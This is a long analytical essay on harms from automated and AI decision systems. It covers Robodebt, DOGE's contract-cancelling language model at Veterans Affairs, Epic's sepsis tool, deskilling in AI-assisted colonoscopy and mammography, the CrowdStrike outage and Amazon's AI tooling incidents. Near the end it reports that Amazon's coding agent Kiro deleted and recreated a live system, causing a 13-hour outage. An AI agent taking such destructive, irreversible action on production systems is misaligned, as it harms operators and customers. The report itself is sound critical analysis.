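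The government announced in 2020 that it would refund what it had collected and cancel the rest. It also paid about A$112 million under a settlement that the court approved in 2021. Documents that came out during the Royal Commission then gave recipients grounds for a more serious claim, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The two sides agreed to a new settlement in 2025, and Justice Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. It is worth up to A$548.5 million on top of the first, including A$475 million for compensation. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

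Robodebt had already lost money before the new settlement. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) put the cost to the government at A$565 million, and the settlement could take it past A$1.1 billion.

Some of the harm was not financial. The judgment refers to many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt, and the new settlement compensates people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death. Nobody has published a reliable count of these deaths. Even so, the harm was far below civilisation scale, in deaths and in its effect on the country's institutions.

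### Why it took three years to stop

Many people noticed the fault, including government lawyers who pointed it out before the scheme existed. The dates below come from the Royal Commission's overview and a timeline in Victoria Legal Aid's *Learning from the failures of Robodebt*.

| Date | Warning | What the government did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers doubt that averaging fits the law | Sent cabinet a proposal that didn't mention averaging |
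| December 2016 | Press reports false debts; the national welfare council writes to the minister | Attacked the critics and kept going |
| June 2017 | A Senate committee recommends a halt | Kept going |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice rejects averaging | Never had the advice finalised |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors find no basis for Madeleine Masterton's debt | Recalculated her debt to nil |
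| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaging alone can't prove a debt | Settled Deanna Amato's case and stopped in November |

The correction lag was just under three years, measured from the first wave of public complaints in December 2016 to the minister's announcement on 19 November 2019. Measured from the start of the scheme in July 2015, it was about four years and four months. The delay accounts for most of the harm, because fewer than a quarter of the eventual 433,000 people had an averaged debt from the online system in January 2017, when newspapers were already reporting its mistakes widely.

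Appeals did little to shorten the lag, although many of them succeeded. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, repeatedly set debts aside because income averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those debts but kept averaging other people's income. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Masterton, whom Victoria Legal Aid represented, took her case to the Federal Court. The department then found other evidence, reduced her debt to nil and hoped the case would end before a judge ruled on the method. An appeal system can therefore reverse many wrong decisions without changing the rule that produces them.

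The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, made matters worse. His staff asked whether averaging was legal. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, gave them a new legal opinion supporting the scheme. When they pressed for the 2014 advice, the department gave them a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported technical problems but was satisfied that the debts were accurate based on the available information. For the next two years, ministers cited his report in response to critics.

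The Royal Commission found "dishonesty and collusion" in efforts to hide the scheme's legal weakness. It also criticised Robodebt for reversing the burden of proof. People had to prove that the government's guess about their earnings was wrong, although the law required the government to know what they had actually earned. The consequences for individual officials have taken longer still. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, and Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that all the investigations recommended in the Royal Commission's sealed final chapter are now complete.

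### What a simple rule can show about AI

Robodebt's calculation was simple division. Anton van den Hengel, an AI researcher in Adelaide, objected in the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt needed more AI, not less* (2023) that the scandal involved no AI, only human decisions that automation had applied on a large scale. He is right about the technology, so the scheme is not evidence of how often machine-learning systems err or whether people can spot their errors. It is also not a clear case of automation bias, because the key officials wanted the savings and had not come to trust a machine after seeing it do well. Several of them had read advice that the method was probably unlawful.

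Robodebt does illustrate other parts of the argument. The government gave a system authority over important decisions before anyone had properly evaluated the trials. It took trained staff out of the process, and when the website failed, it had to hire large numbers of temporary workers to deal with the enquiries. The same error reached every recipient with uneven earnings, because one rule applied to all of them. None of this needed a system clever enough to fool anyone, so the argument may overstate how persuasive a machine has to be when an institution already wants the answer it gives.

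A more capable system might not have helped. No model could recover the fortnightly amounts from an annual total, and a better one could only produce more plausible guesses. The old procedure worked because an officer could ask the employer for the missing facts. An AI agent might do that too, if its designers let it, but the improvement would then come from restoring the inquiry that Robodebt had removed.

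Using language models would change how people challenge bad decisions. Because Robodebt applied the same rule to everyone, one declaration by the Federal Court in Amato's case undermined every debt that rested on averaging alone. A model that judges each file separately may make different errors in each case, so one ruling might not cover them all. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* summarises evidence to a Senate inquiry from Jie Lu, who pointed out that generative AI can produce different content from the same input. The software firm Castlepoint Systems argued that people will struggle to contest a decision if nobody can trace how the system reached it, and would keep language models out of regulatory decisions altogether.

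Van den Hengel told the same inquiry that machines are easier to correct than people, because one can measure a machine's bias but can't expect a biased official to answer truthfully. This argument has some merit, since a researcher with access to a model could run 10,000 test cases through it in an afternoon and find a pattern that would take years to emerge from appeals. But a welfare recipient has no such access. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies tell people when they automate decisions, and that they open their rules and algorithms to independent experts.

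### The contract tool at Veterans Affairs

In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, used a language model to review contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans. The VA had 30 days to review about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in government or health care, wrote a program that used the model to identify contracts the VA could cancel. The investigative news organisation ProPublica reports that he finished the first version on his second day in the job, with an AI system helping to write the code.

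Lavingia instructed the model to label a contract "munchable", meaning it could be cancelled, if it wasn't "directly supporting patient care". ProPublica went through his instructions with experts and found that neither he nor the model had enough knowledge of the VA to judge this. Some of his instructions also conflicted. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* quotes an instruction to spare computer systems that directly support patient care. Yet the tool marked an internet service contract for cancellation, even though hospitals rely on an internet connection for much of their work.

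The tool also valued over a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000, according to Truthout's *How DOGE Created an Error-Prone AI Program to Tear Up Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's main story.

The model labelled a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts munchable, although staff use the lifts to move patients safely and the contract described them as critical safety devices. emptywheel's *ProPublica Explains How DOGE’s AI Cut Support for Veterans Care* reproduces the tool's output, in which every field about the contract reads "not found". Either the program had not passed the relevant text to the model or the model had missed it. The output's stated reasons were that there was no evidence of direct clinical support and that the contract was presumably administrative.

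Robodebt had similarly assumed a debt when a recipient didn't answer, just as the model assumed waste when it found nothing about a contract. But Robodebt's notices didn't explain the sum, while the model supplied a tidy paragraph of reasons. A reviewer with hundreds of contracts to get through could easily mistake that paragraph for the result of an actual examination.

It isn't clear whether reviewers did so. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, told ProPublica that the department cancelled or reduced contracts only after several reviews by its own employees, and praised DOGE's work as a "commonsense precedent". Lavingia conceded that there had been mistakes and said that nobody should simply do what his code recommended. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts that the VA cancelled after the tool listed them, including one that doesn't look like waste, for maintaining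 a gene-sequencing device.

Two dozen is a small number out of 76,000, and staff may have had their own reasons for ending some of those contracts. The most useful figure would be the share of the tool's recommendations that reviewers overturned, because it would indicate how well the human check worked. If they overturned only one in ten, there was probably no effective check. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King tried to find out which contracts the VA had cancelled. ProPublica reports that Blumenthal accused the administration of stonewalling, and that both senators wrote that a list the department supplied in May was full of errors.

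The case therefore shows a government putting a faulty model into an important process within days, but not how much damage the model's errors did. It also suggests that such errors can be harder to notice than Robodebt's. Every Robodebt victim the department reached received a demand for money and so had a reason to object, whereas a patient whose hospital loses a maintenance contract gets no letter and has no decision to appeal. The public learned about the tool's faults largely because its author talked to reporters and published his instructions.

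The models were outdated even in 2025, and a current one would probably misread fewer contract values. It might also be better at flagging when it had too little information. It would still need information about how a particular hospital uses a particular service, which the contract often doesn't include.

### Aged care in 2026

The false intelligence report about a Chinese ship's cargo is a 2026 military example of government staff relying on a chatbot's mistake. The nearest parallel in civilian government is the Integrated Assessment Tool, which Australia uses to decide how much home care an older person receives. The Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research body, released a study of the tool, *Computer Says No*, on 5 November. According to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese report from Australia, the study found that the tool often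 understates what people need, and that the assessors who meet them may not correct the result.

The report calls the tool an algorithm and doesn't identify it as a language model, so it may be closer to Robodebt than to the VA's program. Its human check differs from both. Robodebt removed the officers who used to examine files, while in aged care a trained assessor is still present and can presumably see that the score is wrong, but has no authority to change it. Governments often promise to keep a "human in the loop", but that promise is of little use unless the human can overrule the machine.

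The Centre warned that Australia could repeat Robodebt. The government had accepted all of the Royal Commission's formal recommendations, in full or in principle, in November 2023. Three years later it had finished consulting on a legal framework for automated decisions but had not said when it would publish a draft. Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September 2026, and the House of Representatives is still considering it. The bill would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain them and offer a review.

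### What kept the harm inside one country

Robodebt could not have spread abroad by itself. It combined Australian tax records with Australian benefit rules, so other governments had no use for the code. The VA's tool was just as local. Faulty decisions by one government can hurt people elsewhere, as with the tariff formula the United States announced in April 2025, but most administrative decisions concern people who live under the government that makes them.

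Language models weaken this barrier somewhat, because many governments can buy the same model. If it tended to misread some common kind of document, agencies in several countries might make the same mistake in the same month, though no such international failure is on record. The VA case is a reason not to overstate this risk, because much of the trouble came from Lavingia's instructions, and another agency using the same model with different instructions would not have inherited it. The danger would be greater if one supplier sold 30 welfare ministries a finished product with the instructions built in.

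In Australia, litigation brought by a publicly funded legal service on behalf of individual recipients finally stopped Robodebt. The Royal Commission named four bodies that had failed to obstruct the scheme: the Ombudsman, the tribunal, the information commissioner and the office that coordinates the government's legal services. The officials running the scheme could steer the Ombudsman, disregard the tribunal and leave awkward legal advice in draft, but they could not steer or disregard a Federal Court case. Masterton's claim led the department to ask the Solicitor-General for his opinion. The scheme ended about two months after he gave it, and the court never had to hold a full trial.

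A single well-chosen case can end a programme that affects hundreds of thousands of people. But ending Robodebt took a claimant willing to sue, a legal service with money to represent her and a government that would obey a court. In a country without those things, a similar scheme might continue indefinitely. The Commission's recommendations include publishing significant tribunal decisions, obliging agencies to help the Ombudsman and setting up a body to audit automated decisions. These changes would make the weaker checks harder to ignore.

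It also mattered that the judges and legal aid lawyers didn't rely on Robodebt's calculations and could check the law and the payslips themselves. If tribunals and complaints offices come to rely on the same models as the departments they supervise, they could miss the same errors. This hasn't happened on a large scale, but government use is growing. The Senate inquiry cites a 2024 study that found automated decision-making in every portfolio of the New South Wales government, with little generative AI so far but considerable interest in it.

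Although courts are slow, they could repair much of the damage from Robodebt because most of it was financial and the government had records of whom it had charged. Even so, Services Australia, the agency that succeeded the department, expects individually assessed compensation payments to begin only in mid-2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended. Refunds can't help people who have died, so if the typical error in an automated system were fatal, a three-year delay in correction would leave most of the harm beyond repair.

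## Medical AI, missed diagnoses and the loss of clinical skill

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-records software, released a tool that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis so that staff could act sooner. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool, but it turned out to miss most sepsis cases.

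Staff could overrely on that tool, but hospitals never depended on it, because their doctors kept diagnosing sepsis themselves. In colonoscopy and breast screening, the worry is more often overdependence, because doctors may lose the skill to work without AI, or hospitals may lose the staff they would need to do so.

### Epic's sepsis tool

The tool seemed accurate when Epic tested it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay "AI as Normal Technology", one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so this input partly gave away the answer.

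Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at three o'clock, the tool raises its score at four because of the order, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at five. In the test results, the tool would appear to have predicted sepsis an hour early. On the ward, its alert would reach a doctor who had suspected sepsis an hour before.

When outside researchers tested the tool in 2021, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives its "area under the curve" as 0.63. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the tool scored the sepsis patient higher 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Hundreds of hospitals used the software, but it did not perform equally badly in all of them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level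 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests ranging from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

The Knight essay attributes the episode to the difficulty of finding such errors in complex models, and cites it as a reason to expect slow adoption wherever safety is at stake. Neither point fits this case very well, because Epic's first model was a form of logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method, and it was already in wide use when the 2021 test came out.

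In 2022 Epic released a new version that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the old version at every site. At a setting that caught 60 per cent of cases, staff would have had to check between four and eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. To find one who would develop sepsis within 12 hours, they would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts.

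The new tool also can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis before they had a usable score. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the tool caught there from 60 per cent to about 42. The alert threshold that caught 60 per cent of included cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so the tool could perform very differently at a hospital that copied another's threshold.

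By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original. That was four years after the outside test and three years after Epic released a replacement. Hospitals commonly install such tools without first testing them on their own patients, which helps explain why a bad one can stay in use for so long.

Nobody knows how many people the first version harmed, if any. When the tool fails to give an alert, the patient is harmed only if the staff would have looked harder without the tool, as when a nurse takes the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient is fine. A hospital that switched the tool off would have gone back to the care it gave before 2018.

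### Bad advice that doctors follow and good advice that they ignore

Experiments can measure automation bias more directly, because the researchers decide when the AI is wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct advice from an AI system made them much more accurate, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without help. The review reports a tenfold gain from correct advice, which presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above one in ten can't rise tenfold. In related studies, juniors and non-specialists agreed with wrong advice more often, and people deferred more when the advice was harder to check. Explanations from the AI did not reliably help, and sometimes increased people's trust in a wrong answer.

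Doctors prone to automation bias can still make fewer mistakes with AI than without it. Suppose doctors get 70 per cent of cases right unaided, 90 per cent with correct advice and 40 per cent with wrong advice. They do better with the AI as long as it is right more than 60 per cent of the time. But errors become more likely for the patients the AI gets wrong, and if every hospital uses the same system, these may be the same kind of patient everywhere.

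Some of the pressure on doctors to agree with AI comes from the hospital rather than their own psychology. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University, imagines a doctor having to defend wrongly overruling an AI system. Agreeing with the system may look safer for the doctor's career. Australia's aged care assessors have no authority to overrule their tool, but even doctors who have that authority may be reluctant to use it.

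Doctors also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use a large language model as well as the usual reference sources, and they scored 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 74 per cent for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model on its own scored 92 per cent, according to Sánchez, so the doctors with access to it evidently missed most of the benefit it could have given them.

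The comparison somewhat overstates the model's ability, because whoever wrote the cases had already chosen which facts to include. At a bedside, someone has to find those facts. The gap between what a model can do alone and what people achieve with it could be even wider for patients who consult a chatbot at home, since they have to choose which symptoms to mention and have little medical knowledge to judge the reply with.

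*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance, and suggests that training doctors to use AI may increase the benefit. But Sánchez cites another trial in which doctors with such training still followed a model's wrong advice, so the training may not protect them from AI's mistakes.

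Some evidence also suggests that doctors keep their own judgement in ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot helped prepare patients' visits to specialists. When the researchers tried to tell from the specialists' notes which patients had used it, they could do little better than guess, so the doctors were not copying its assessments wholesale. The trial can't show what the doctors would have done with a seriously wrong assessment.

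### The Swedish mammography trial

Much of the best evidence that AI helps patients comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned women attending breast screening to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard procedure. Sánchez, summarising the trial's three published analyses, reports that among 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. It also cut the radiologists' reading by 44 per cent.

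Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some tumours would never have caused any trouble. The trial's latest analysis therefore compared rates of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, but AI-supported reading met the trial's test for being no worse than standard reading. It also caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for standard reading, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women.

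The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers than the control group (75 against 89) and fewer large ones. None of the analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or how many harmless tumours doctors treated. The trial is still much stronger evidence than any behind the first sepsis tool, because it compared women's outcomes under each system and followed the women after screening.

The trial also shows how a health service could become dependent on a good system. Suppose a screening programme responds to the 44 per cent fall in work by employing 44 per cent fewer radiologists. If the AI then fails, each remaining radiologist must read about 79 per cent more mammograms to restore double reading. The programme would depend too much on the AI even if its radiologists had lost no skill. It could avoid this by keeping the staff and giving them other work that can be postponed if the AI fails,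 but it would then save much less on wages.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI tools mark suspicious growths on the screen as the camera moves.

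In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly use such a tool perform without it. They looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. The trial required the AI to be on some days and off others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Using past records, the researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to allow doctors time to get used to the tool.

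The comparison covered 1,443 examinations, 795 before and 648 after, by 19 doctors. Each had done over 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true fall could be small or very large. The rate fell at all four centres, and the overall fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

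The rate with AI switched on was 25.3 per cent. AI looks helpful compared with the 22.4 per cent that doctors managed without it in the same months, but useless or worse compared with the 28.4 per cent they had managed before it arrived, although that second difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues point out that earlier trials may have a similar problem. If doctors in a trial's comparison group were using AI on other days, they may have been performing below their old standard, in which case the trial would exaggerate AI's benefit.

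The main weakness is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the four centres used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggests that the extra work could have tired or hurried the doctors. The new patients may also have differed in ways the records don't show, and the reason for the examination was unknown in over a third of cases.

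Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study has no data on how long doctors spent looking while withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. The biggest falls also came at the two centres with the highest starting rates, one of which began at 39.7 per cent. An unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three months, with or without AI. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change.

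Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that somebody with 27 years' experience could lose it in three months, and thinks the doctors may just have changed their habits. In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", where doctors practise a task less because a tool does it for them. They think reallocation is dangerous only if hospitals let people lose the skills they need when the tool fails or misleads them. Budzyń and colleagues reply that their study generates hypotheses, and they call for trials to test them.

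### Testing the result in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This is easier to record than adenoma detection, which requires a laboratory result.

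Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the final rate was no different from the initial one. Among the six experienced doctors, the rates were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent, and did not change significantly at any stage. The researchers found no sign that using AI had either taught the doctors anything lasting or weakened their skills.

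This is better evidence than the Polish study in some respects, since the researchers planned the comparison in advance and included far more examinations per doctor. But it doesn't rule out a moderate loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and some of them did very few examinations in the last phase (one did 14).

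The two studies also tested different things, since the Polish doctors were switching between AI and no AI from day to day, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, it is closer to a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, and a hospital could recover from it quickly. They also cite a three-year Japanese study (Okumura et al., 2026) in which detection without AI did not decline, although the doctors' growing experience complicates that result as well.

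### What happens if the AI is withdrawn

The table compares the number of patients in whom doctors would find at least one adenoma in 100,000 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after AI is withdrawn. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which detection was 36.7 per cent without AI and 44.7 per cent with it. The first row assumes that these rates apply and that, once doctors are used to AI, their unaided detection rate falls by six percentage points, as in Poland. The second row assumes that the unaided doctors in the trials had already lost six points, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect may have happened to some extent. The last two rows use the Polish and Norwegian rates directly.

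| Assumptions | Before AI | With AI | AI withdrawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from the 44 trials, then a six-point loss | 36,700 | 44,700 | 30,700 |
| The same trials, if unaided doctors had already lost six points | 42,700 | 44,700 | 36,700 |
| Polish rates | 28,400 | 25,300 | 22,400 |
| Norwegian rates, less experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31,900 | 39,500 | 36,300 |

In the first row, doctors find adenomas in 8,000 more patients with AI than they did before the hospital adopted it, and in 6,000 fewer when it is unavailable. The AI would have to be unavailable for 57 per cent of examinations before patients were worse off than if the hospital had never adopted it. If it were unavailable for 1 per cent, doctors would still find adenomas in about 7,860 more patients. Under the second set of assumptions, the break-even point drops to 25 per cent, which is still far more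 than any hospital would tolerate. With the Polish rates, AI brings no gain to offset the loss, so the hospital shouldn't have adopted it.

In deciding whether to accept dependence on AI, how much it helps when it is working therefore matters more than how much skill doctors lose. That benefit is uncertain in colonoscopy. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial at centres that already found many adenomas, showed that AI was no worse than standard practice but did not show that it raised the detection rate. Most of the extra adenomas found with AI were tiny. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. Zhou's hospital tried a system for three months, found no benefit and stopped using it, which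 is easy to do before anyone depends on the system.

### When dependence is worth accepting

Ibrahim and colleagues gave the calculator as an example of a tool that causes a tolerable loss of skill. Few medical tools are as reliable as a calculator, but a less reliable tool can still be worth using if the alternative is worse. Sánchez describes a trial in which an AI system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its results. It detected 87.2 per cent of cases. A clinic with no eye specialist would lose little by depending on that system, because it has no specialist skill to lose and its patients might otherwise go unscreened. But the system's performance would be a poor reason for a hospital to dismiss good specialists.

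Where doctors do have skills worth protecting, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off, on patients or in simulations, and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. Under the first row's assumptions, doing 5 per cent of examinations without AI would mean about 400 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 100,000. Even if this practice preserved the doctors' skill completely, it would increase the total number of patients with a detected adenoma only if the AI were out of action for more than about 23 days a year. Simulation avoids these missed detections but takes up doctors' time.

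Practising without AI may not preserve doctors' skills, either. The Polish doctors did 47 per cent of their later examinations without AI, far more than any realistic programme of AI-off days would provide, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, more practice of the same kind would probably not have prevented it. Doctors may need feedback on what they missed, or a method that makes them search the screen properly before they see the AI's suggestions. In an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors moved their eyes over less of the image when AI was on. Van de Sande's fellow correspondents Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite this experiment and worry that trainees who learn with AI may never develop a good search technique.

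Hospitals have more reason to keep a fallback when one fault could withdraw the same AI from many of them for months, because they could not send patients to one another. People also need enough skill to notice when a system that is still running starts to give bad answers. Bowel screening usually leaves some time to recover, because adenomas take years to become cancer and a doctor can repeat the examination, but a patient with sepsis may have less than a day.

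Diagnosis is already so fallible that AI could do great harm or great good without any dramatic accident. Sánchez cites an estimate by Newman-Toker and colleagues that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year in the United States. If AI made these outcomes 10 per cent more common nationwide, about 80,000 more people would be killed or disabled each year, and it would take more than 12 years for the additional harm to reach a million people. A 10 per cent improvement would spare the same number, so refusing good AI because doctors might come to depend on it may also lead to deaths.

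To cause civilisation-scale harm by error alone, medical AI would therefore have to make diagnosis worse in many countries, or for many years, without anyone correcting it. The errors could persist for years. More than 100 organisations were still using a discredited sepsis tool in 2025, and hospitals don't routinely count diagnostic errors, so they could easily mistake a 10 per cent rise for the ordinary failures of medicine. Norway's colonoscopy registry, by contrast, records how often each doctor finds polyps, so a fall of the size reported in Poland would show up there within months if somebody looked.

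## AI-written code and software that everyone depends on

Errors in medical AI would add up slowly, but a software fault can reach many countries within an hour. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Hospitals, banks and airlines lost computers they needed.

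AI did not cause that failure, but the failure is a useful benchmark for how much damage one ordinary mistake in widely installed software can do. The damage fell far short of a million deaths.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's program, Falcon, runs on customers' computers and monitors them for signs of an attack. To detect new kinds of attack without changing the program itself, the company often sends out small files of patterns to look for.

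CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of pattern that the company introduced in February 2024. The pattern type had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare them with. This did no harm for five months because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never needed the missing value. One of the patterns sent out on 19 July had a specific criterion in that field. The program looked for a 21st value, read memory past the end of its list, and crashed Windows.

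Several checks should have caught this. The engineers' tests also used a wildcard in the 21st field, so they passed. An automated validator approved the new file because it was also designed on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values. The program lacked a routine safeguard to stop it from reading past the end of a list. CrowdStrike also sent the file to all its customers at once instead of starting with a small group. Its engineers had written the patterns, which are separate from the product's machine-learning models.

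CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, so the correction lag was short, but recovery took much longer. Falcon loads early when a computer starts, so many machines crashed again at every restart and somebody had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows machines online with Falcon was back to more than 97 per cent of its level in the week before the update by 24 July, and to about 99 per cent by 29 July. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines that were working again was probably lower.

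Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Claims Journal (2024) breaks the estimate down by industry, with losses of $1.94 billion for healthcare companies, $1.15 billion for banks, and an average of $143 million per airline, compared with $6 million per manufacturer. Insurance would cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the total. The worldwide loss must have been higher, since the estimate leaves out smaller companies, public bodies and the rest of the world.

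Less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines crashed. The crashes did so much damage because Falcon's buyers tend to be large organisations that other people depend on. According to CIO Dive, the outage hit three-quarters of the healthcare companies on the list. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* notes that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working. An organisation with a mixture of systems therefore still had some working computers.

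### What AI tools have broken so far

The best-known disputes over AI and outages concern Amazon, whose cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs the computers behind a large part of the internet. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also mentions a 15-hour AWS failure in October 2025 that disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite and the payment app Venmo. Amazon blamed that failure on a bug in its automation software, so it is, like CrowdStrike's outage, an example of the disruption conventional software can cause.

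The reported AI failure, in December 2025, was much smaller. The Financial Times, as summarised by The Standard, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the failure affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also said the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage was false.

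The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon doesn't deny in its statement that Kiro made the change. It argues that any tool or person with the same access could have done the same damage. That is true, but it doesn't rule out a fault in Kiro, because a person might have hesitated before deleting a working system. Amazon has since required a second engineer to review access to live systems. Its managers had set a target for 80 per cent of developers to use Kiro every week, which would have led many people to use a tool they had not chosen.

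In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in a week. During one, customers could not check out or see prices for six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note for a meeting, which listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who work with AI.

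Even by Amazon's account, an engineer at one of the world's most experienced software companies relied on a wrong answer and damaged a live system. This is an example of overreliance, not evidence about AI-written code. Outsiders can't tell how much AI contributed to the other three incidents without records that Amazon has not published.

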